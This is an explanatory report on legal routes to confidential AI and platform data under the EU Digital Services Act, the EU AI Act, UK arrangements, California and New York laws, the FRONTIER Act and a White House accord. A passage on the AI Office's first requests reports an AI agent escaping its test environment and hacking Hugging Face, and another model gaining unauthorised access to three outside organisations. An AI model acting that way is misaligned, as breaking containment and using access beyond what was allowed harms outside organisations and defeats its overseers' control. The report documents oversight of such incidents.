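Suppose researchers ask for the rules a moderation model uses to flag posts, and the platform fears that spammers would exploit the rules if they leaked. The platform could offer to show the rules in a secure environment, or it could instead offer the model's error rates for each type of post. The error rates might be enough to study how often the model removes harmless posts, but not why.

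The coordinator has 15 days to decide. It must consider whether the platform has substantiated the alleged vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the chosen access method already reduces the risk. It can ask either side for more information and consult experts with no ties to either. As in the Austrian credit case, a public authority weighs the company's interest in secrecy against another party's need for the information. Fifteen days is a short time to judge a technical claim about an unfamiliar system, and a coordinator without its own experts may find it hard to reject such a claim.

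A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to request mediation, which it must pay for. The coordinator may decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the request to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last at most another 40 working days. If they fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands. A dispute that used every period in full would end about eight months after the original application, even if the coordinator never extended its first deadline.

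A court case could take longer. Coimisiún na Meán notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act expressly gives platforms a right to appeal or refuse a request. But the delegated act lets the parties go to court before, during or after mediation. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law.

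### Using the data and publishing results

Once access opens, the platform has three working days to notify the coordinator. The researchers may use the data only for the approved project. They need a new application to add a colleague, continue past the end date, or use the same data for a second study. The coordinator can end their access early if they no longer meet the conditions, but must first give them a chance to respond.

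The researchers must publish their results free of charge. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act gives the platform a right to approve the findings before publication, although the coordinator may consider a proposed confidentiality agreement when it sets the terms of access.

Vetted researchers may find it difficult to publish in scientific journals, because they cannot share the data with peer reviewers. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect this to make findings harder to check and reproduce, and they suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. A second team could apply for the same data and repeat the analysis, but it would have to go through the whole procedure itself.

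### What researchers can ask about AI systems

The DSA's drafters had social media and online shops in mind, but these services depend heavily on AI. The delegated act's preamble gives examples of data that researchers can request, including:

- what individual users saw and how they responded;
- the data a platform uses to personalise its recommendations;
- results of tests on new features before release, including A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions to different users and compares the results;
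- data on automated moderation systems, including records of changes to them.

A researcher studying whether a video app recommends self-harm content to teenagers could use the first two to measure how much of it they saw. Access to the test results, which is a form of outside-the-box access, might reveal that the company knew a new ranking method would increase that amount before releasing the method to everyone.

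The list does not mention source code or a model's weights, but a researcher could still request them, because Coimisiún na Meán's answers allow applicants who meet the conditions to request any type of data. However, the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by taking the word to mean predefined, anonymised sets of totals. A platform that read it this way might refuse to provide an internal memo about a failed test, even though the memo could be more useful than another set of totals.

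Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, though researchers may request unlisted data too. In a talk on 16 September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

### ChatGPT and AI search

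On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

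Researchers will then be able to seek OpenAI's internal data under Article 40(4). OpenAI reports under the DSA through an Irish company, so Coimisiún na Meán would presumably decide on their applications. A study of how ChatGPT selects and ranks the websites it cites should fall within the law's scope fairly easily.

A study of the alerts to parents might not be covered, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think there is a case that the chat function counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but regard the question as open. They point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service.

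If the law covers the chat function, the alerts would be a good subject for an application, because the systemic risks the law lists include harm to minors and to mental well-being. The researcher could request the conversations and alert records that an auditor would need, and would probably get access to them in a secure environment. Someone who applied at the start of January 2027 might wait until about the end of April for an answer, even if the regulator met its deadline.

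Google's search engine was designated before it added AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its results. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, applied for Google's internal data in the first week of the new rules. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that the group was already using vetted access for this, but AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only a request. The Commission can also investigate without waiting for a researcher. In April 2026, Italy's coordinator asked it to assess AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

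### The first year's record

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the main subjects.

In September, nearly four months later, Weller said that coordinators had approved no applications, according to Bruns's notes. This account is second-hand, but it fits Matheson's earlier statement that the Irish regulator had not yet issued a request. If it is right, no platform had delivered any data under Article 40(4) almost eleven months after the delegated act took effect, and coordinators had issued no request that a platform could dispute.

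The number of refusals is harder to establish because coordinators do not publish details of rejected applications on the portal, though the Dutch team published its own refusal. The standard 80 working days for AlgorithmWatch's application would have run out around the end of February 2026, so by September the application had either failed or taken much longer.

The record on public data is longer. Article 40(12) separately requires platforms to give researchers access to data that anyone can see on their services, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform and do not need to belong to a research organisation. X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to conference notes on Snurblog, Bruns's website. Differences between the applicants may explain part of this, but a gap this large is still a good reason to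 have a regulator decide who qualifies.

So far, all the Commission's enforcement over researcher access has concerned public data. It opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, over researcher access, its paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

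The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the DSA text published by the Council of the European Union, and this power covers platforms that ignore a request under Article 40(4). But the Commission cannot punish a platform for withholding data that no coordinator has requested, and for now researchers' applications are stuck at the coordinators.

### Objections to the scheme

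The most obvious complaint is delay. Coordinators question applicants over several rounds, according to Weller, and the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) lets the Irish regulator demand more information at any time before it decides. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame for the refusal of their application. They applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance, and they warn that incomplete applications lengthen the queue for everyone. These problems were a good excuse for the delay in February 2026, when the guidance came out, but a weaker one by September, when no application had yet been approved.

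Applications are also expensive to prepare. A team may need help from data protection officers, security specialists and lawyers. If it spans several universities, it may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak. It has to submit a separate application for each platform. Goanta and Iamnitchi nevertheless defend strict safeguards, because the data can expose serious weaknesses in European society. Platforms have gone further and argued that researchers cannot be trusted with such sensitive data. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell it.

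Security requirements should depend on the data a team requests. Private messages need strong protection, but the aggregate results of an A/B test contain much less personal information. Article 40(8) ties the requirements to each request, so coordinators could ask for less when the data is less sensitive. Researchers cannot tell whether coordinators will do so until some applications have been approved.

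Some critics object to the law's restriction to systemic risks in the EU. *Data Access for Researchers*, from CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, argues that this narrows the range of possible research and may push applicants to interpret the risks creatively. One reply is that the categories are already broad and include illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public health. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* explains that researchers outside the EU may also apply. But this doesn't help a researcher in Argentina who wants to study an Argentine election. And no one could use Article 40 to find out how often ChatGPT's alerts reach parents in the United States, unless the answer would also explain a risk in the EU.

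The affiliation rule excludes freelance researchers and most journalists. It is stricter than the New Jersey protective orders, which excluded people with competing interests but did not require experts to belong to a research organisation. Coimisiún na Meán does say, though, that a civil society organisation can qualify if it conducts scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. Everyone else can ask for public data. This may be enough for a journalist investigating political advertising, but it includes hardly any evidence about a chatbot's safeguards, because the chatbot's conversations are private.

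The rule also makes it difficult for companies that test AI systems commercially to qualify, even if they have more relevant experience than a university team. Requiring independence from commercial interests sensibly protects against a rival using research as a pretext for access. But a specialist firm might have to work through a university, and each employee who handled the data would still need to meet the conditions personally.

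## The EU AI Act: secrets shown to the regulator and its experts

Unlike the Digital Services Act, the European Union's AI Act gives researchers no right to apply for a company's internal data. Companies disclose their secrets to public authorities instead. Outsiders see those secrets only if an authority appoints them as experts or a developer takes them on as evaluators.

The broadest powers concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks such as those to public health and security. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

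### Documents first, then the model

The Act requires developers to keep documentation on how they trained and tested a model. Under *Article 91* of the amended Act, the Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This outside-the-box access could extend to internal test results and incident records.

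If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to do this to investigate a systemic risk, even if nobody suspects the developer of breaking the law. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives these limits for breaches of the rules on these models.

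Article 92 mentions source code but leaves the details to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the servers that host it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would keep the test questions secret.

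The defence experts in the Ellis case would have benefited from such terms. But the Commission has to specify in its decision which tools and components it wants, and an official who doesn't know that a program needs certain files to run could leave them out.

### Who examines the material

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them, which seems sensible because a strict ban would exclude many people who have tested advanced models. The developer under evaluation can object to an expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

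The European Commission can choose experts through an open call, through public procurement, or directly from the Act's scientific panel. It appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia. Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, the Commission reports.

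The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation. If a third of its members, or 20 people, agree, it can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission decides whether to act in either case. A panel member who wants to see a developer's test results therefore needs 19 colleagues and then the Commission to agree, and the request must serve the panel's official tasks.

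### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78, as reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, sets confidentiality rules for the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public security and the integrity of investigations.

The article also allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk or exercise their powers, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a leak, but a researcher who doubts the AI Office's conclusions a few years later may find that the office no longer has the evidence.

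Article 78's confidentiality rules still allow authorities to exchange information with one another and issue warnings, and companies must still provide information under criminal law. The Commission and national governments can share secrets with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Article 78 also exempts the cases listed in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct in the public interest. An expert working on an AI Office evaluation would be unwise to rely on this exemption without legal advice, because the EU treaties impose a separate duty of professional secrecy on such experts.

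A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 favours companies because regulators face a high threshold for disclosure, while a company can often block access just by calling information confidential. The first point misreads the article, since "strictly necessary" limits what an authority may request, not what it may disclose. The second was more plausible before July 2026. The new rules let the Commission require a company facing a possible fine, or anyone else whose documents are on file, to justify each claim of secrecy. The Commission may also require a redacted version and a short description of each passage removed. If they don't comply, it can treat the information as not confidential. It can also overrule a valid claim if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the owner a week to object.

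These rules mainly serve the accused company's right to defend itself. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly all the documents in the file without redactions, including those other companies submitted, but independent researchers have no equivalent right. The Commission sets terms for the lawyers and experts much like those of a court's protective order. It must know their names in advance, they may not be employees of the accused company, and they may use the documents only for the case.

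### What applies after the July 2026 changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It left Articles 91 and 92 in place and gave the AI Office further powers over complete AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them.

| Power | Position in early December 2026 | Publicly known use |
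|---|---|---|
| Demand documents about general-purpose models (Article 91) | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluate general-purpose models (Article 92) | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026; detailed rules in force since 10 August | None announced |
| Inspect companies and order access to certain AI systems (Article 75a) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | None announced |
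| Obtain the source code of high-risk systems (Article 74) | Little practical use until the high-risk requirements apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 | None announced |

Under Article 74, an authority seeking source code must also show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and that tests based on the company's own data and documents have failed to settle the matter. New Jersey's appeal judges similarly found outside testing insufficient before they ordered access to TrueAllele's code.

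The new Article 75a covers AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT is covered because OpenAI also built its underlying model, whether or not it counts as a search engine. AI Office staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its employees. They can order the company to keep documents and explain its system, and they can bring in outside experts and auditors.

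The AI Office could in principle use these powers to obtain the records of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. But it can use them only to enforce the AI Act, and no rule in the Act clearly requires such an alert to work. The office might argue that the alerts are a safeguard against a systemic risk, or that a failed alert breaches the ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities, but neither argument looks easy to make. The Omnibus's preamble also prevents officials from using information gathered under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, unless the company agrees. So even if the Commission had already obtained the alert records under the Digital Services Act, it might need OpenAI's permission to use them under the AI Act.

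### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office asked developers how they protect their models from theft and monitor use after release. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported.

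That summer, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

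The scientific panel discussed the incidents at a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions to the requests. The companies had to report every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* outlined these questions in November but did not include the replies.

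This episode is decent evidence that legal force matters, because the AI Office could ask again when voluntary disclosure fell short. A company that ignores a request may receive a second one, backed by a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman in September mentioned recalling models in extreme cases.

Lawyers dispute how far the power reaches, and neither side can be sure until a court rules. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, a developer could refuse to hand over records of a failure during testing, when outside scrutiny might do the most good. The Commission could reply that an escape during testing is relevant to the risks of models already on sale.

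### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can also give outsiders access themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Developers who don't sign must comply in some other way. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, since the Omnibus's preamble notes that such codes have limited legal effect.

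Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test each model that poses systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The developer chooses them and must give them enough access, information and time to do the work.

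A signatory may skip external evaluators in two situations. The first is when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed a full assessment. Roughly, this means that the new model scores no higher on tests of the relevant dangerous abilities and has no known difference that would raise the risk. The second is when the signatory has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

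Both exemptions rely heavily on the developer's judgement. A company that underestimates a new model's abilities could wrongly conclude that it needs no external check. The Code provides some protection by requiring the developer to justify the lack of external evaluators in a report to the AI Office. That report may be redacted only where national security law requires it.

After release, signatories also promise free access for an "adequate number" of external evaluators. Evaluators get access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. They can apply under criteria that the developer publishes. If they follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws, the developer can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 working days. Independent researchers have no better route to access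 under the AI Act's system, but the developer decides whom to admit. The promise covers only models, so an evaluator could not demand internal memos or chat logs.

The AI Office is trying to make the choice of evaluators less subjective. It proposed a scoring system at a July 2026 workshop attended by experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators would be scored on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's management, money and operations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office says this is its current thinking and may change.

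The AI Office has also begun to consider embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer for an extended period with employee-like access. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, the AI Office asked experts whether that access should include training data, incident records and logs of how the company uses its own models. It also asked when a developer should be able to redact or delay a report, and whether the report should note any redaction that affects its conclusions. The workshop on these questions will take place in January 2027, so they are still open and have not yet led to requirements.

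### What the public learns

The Act gives authorities access to material that a company would never publish, but it gives the public few ways to learn what the authorities found. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches by AI systems under its supervision, including the company's name and any penalty, but it can leave out confidential information. Neither the Omnibus nor the July rules add such a duty for decisions about general-purpose models, and the July rules don't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation.

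The Code requires little more. Signatories must publish a summary of their safety reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. If the AI Office evaluated a model, found a serious weakness and persuaded the developer to fix it, the public would be safer but might never hear about the weakness or be able to judge whether the fix was good enough.

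When Google signed the Code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. That concern applies more to publishing a training method than to showing it to an official bound to confidentiality by Article 78. A leak by an official could still do damage, and an agency holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for hackers.

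### Whether the AI Office has the staff

The reviewers' expertise limits what a confidential review can find. Officials need to know which experiments to run with a model's weights and to notice which tests are missing from a thousand pages of results.

The Omnibus now requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But this duty is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and sets no minimum number of staff. The office can reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has found a breach. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Effective enforcement also depends on national governments giving their own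 authorities enough resources, according to the same statement.

Early opinion from the industry's side is fairly favourable. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the regulator, wrote that the AI Office had "done its homework" before sending its requests. Civil society groups seem more worried about political support, and in November 2026 they urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Good requests are encouraging, but writing them takes less skill than fully evaluating a model. The office has not yet announced such an evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would carry one out.

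### Britain's voluntary agreements

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, examines models before release but has no legal power to demand them. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to co-operate. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had given the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

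This arrangement avoids the dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, and a developer may share more freely with testers who cannot fine it. But the institute could not have demanded more information, whereas the AI Office did so when OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents were insufficient. Publication also depends on developers' co-operation. When the institute released results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours, so readers learned that some had weak safeguards but not which ones.

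## United States law: redacted public documents and proposals for required auditors

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose confidential information to officials but little to the public. California and New York focus more on public disclosure. Their laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents, but allow them to redact trade secrets and passages that could endanger security. Neither state requires an outside audit, though a bill in Congress would.

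### What California lets developers remove

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

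The text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the redacted information for five years.

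But the law gives no official an express right to read that information. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would presumably have to open an investigation or sue to see it. An unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document non-compliant, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in the top category. But someone would first have to suspect, from the developer's description alone, that the missing passage did not need to be redacted.

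Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. The largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents, so readers may learn how many there were but not whose models were involved.

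Employees are perhaps the people most likely to expose a bad redaction. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage catastrophic risks from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees, so an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot rely on it.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. ChatGPT's failures to alert parents fall outside this definition, however many families they affect.

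### New York's version

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Redactions must be "necessary" on the same grounds as in California, and large developers must send quarterly summaries of internal risks to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that in both states, developers can report on a new model as required by using the "system card" that many companies already publish at release.

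New York is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Mondaq. A new office in the department can also write rules, and it might use them to define a proper justification for a redaction, which California leaves to the developer. But the final act drops the requirement in earlier drafts that developers hire an outside auditor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

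### Could redactions defeat these laws?

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argued that they could. The article appeared on the legal website Lawfare two weeks before SB 53 became law and examined draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois.

Trade-secret law can protect a testing procedure, knowledge of what doesn't work, or even the fact that a model has a particular ability, if secrecy gives the company an edge. A developer may therefore be entitled to redact the information that readers of a public document need. For example, if it invented a very efficient safety test that a rival could copy after learning the basic idea, it could lawfully redact the whole description. Readers would then have to trust that the model had passed a worthwhile test.

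Developers can also make doubtful claims, which stand until someone disputes them. Hattingh thought the draft bills would in practice treat every redaction as valid.

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and trade secrets count as property. As the pesticide case showed, the owner's claim depends on how much secrecy it could reasonably expect. A state that lets AI developers withhold every trade secret now may give them a reasonable expectation of secrecy and make a stricter law harder to defend later.

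Hattingh proposed that states forbid trade-secret redactions of information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and that they set up a procedure for officials to challenge redactions. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already have such a procedure, and they let members of the public petition for a challenge.

California's final text contains neither change. Its bill was also the only one of the four that gave the attorney general no right to request the unredacted document, and the final text still gives none. However, it permits only redactions that are necessary, not all those a developer considers necessary, so a court could overrule the company. Doubtful redactions would still be very hard to detect.

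The constitutional worry seems less pressing. Monsanto lost its claim for data it submitted after the law had stopped promising secrecy, which suggests that a state could change its rules for future documents. Hattingh's best evidence to the contrary is a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a state law on disclosing tobacco ingredients. The court found that the tobacco companies could expect secrecy, even though nobody had promised it, because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. Ten years of unchallenged redactions might give AI developers a similar argument.

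Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of the redactions in the first documents released under SB 53. A low count would not prove Hattingh wrong, because the law requires summaries of risk assessments and a description of the developer's approach, so a company can write less instead of redacting. It must describe and justify its redactions, but it does not have to explain what it left out. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits such omissions to some extent, though a vague summary can still be accurate. The freedom to omit information is probably a bigger gap than the one Hattingh identified, and neither of the proposed changes would close it.

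### The FRONTIER Act: two kinds of outside examiner

An outside examiner with access to a company's records could read the redacted passages in its public documents and the material left out of them. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require such examinations. The bill supplies the text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

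The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require public documents much like California's. It would also require annual audits of large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest by an "independent verification organization" (a "verifier" below).

| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years |
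| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards good enough? |
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer, from competent firms; neither may have a financial interest in the other | The developer, from organisations that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| What the examiner can demand | Unredacted documents, records, systems and interviews with staff, as far as reasonably necessary | The same |
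| Confidentiality | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the work to take place on its premises | The developer may set reasonable conditions, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months; the developer then publishes a redacted copy |

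The confidentiality terms for the annual audit are worrying because they would let a developer impose conditions like Cybergenetics' pen-and-paper terms in New Jersey. An auditor might have a right to see every record but no practical way to compare them.

The terms are better for verifiers, who must also describe in their reports any material limits on their access. Under a rule like that, the experts in the Ellis case could have stated in their report that files were missing.

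The bill would provide most of the challenge procedure that Hattingh wanted. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could ask for a review if they think a redaction in a verifier's report goes too far. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would decide within 30 days and could read the full report in private. Developers would also have to send the under secretary a complete copy of any safety document they publish with redactions, although a separate clause on the annual audit mentions only the redacted report. Members of the public could not ask for a review, and the verifiers' reports would be exempt from federal freedom of information law.

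But the bill has no public-interest exception, and it adds a ground for redaction that SB 53 lacks, the protection of a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". There is good reason to protect these, since attackers can exploit a detailed account of a safeguard. However, much of a safety report is about safeguards, so a developer that read the phrase broadly could redact most of the document. How much developers could withhold would depend largely on how firmly the under secretary reviewed their claims.

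Verifiers would have mixed incentives. The developer chooses and presumably pays them, so they may be reluctant to risk losing a client. But the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

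The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. A verifier that followed the rules cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. Few firms would accept the work without some protection, but near-total immunity removes one of the usual reasons to be careful.

### When assessment protects the company

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital rights group, warned that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Such a system could also miss the most important sources of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers'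 behaviour much.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because its examiners would look only at catastrophic risks, which it defines much as California does. A developer could truthfully advertise a good report from a federally licensed verifier even if its chatbot responded badly to suicidal teenagers, and many customers would probably assume the report covered such failures.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of them or incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. Laws protecting minors would survive, so a state could presumably still order an audit of the alerts to parents. For catastrophic risks, giving up state rules in exchange for the federal bill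 looks reasonable if the department enforces it well, since neither state law gives outsiders access comparable to a verifier's. But if the department licensed weak verifiers, California could not require a stricter audit.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further step by early September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

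### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred to rely on promises. On September 29, 2026, the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Donald Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess it, and have an independent committee of the board oversee everyone involved.

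The accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that is light-touch by design and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies choose their own auditors. Each auditor will have to negotiate a contract that sets what it may demand and what it must keep secret. If a company refuses a demand, the auditor will have no regulator or judge to turn to.

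*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the companies would hire outside auditors by December 31, with dates in January for standards on controls and for reviews by their boards. The companies would therefore hire the auditors before agreeing on the standards for controls. This may be harmless if the contracts are flexible, but an auditor who has already agreed on access and a fee is poorly placed to ask for more if the standards require it.

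In *Schellman CEO*, a comment piece about a "giant loophole" (the headline's phrase) in the accord, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still fair, because a voluntary pact does not stop a company from hiring an evaluator that lacks the skill or independence to find problems.

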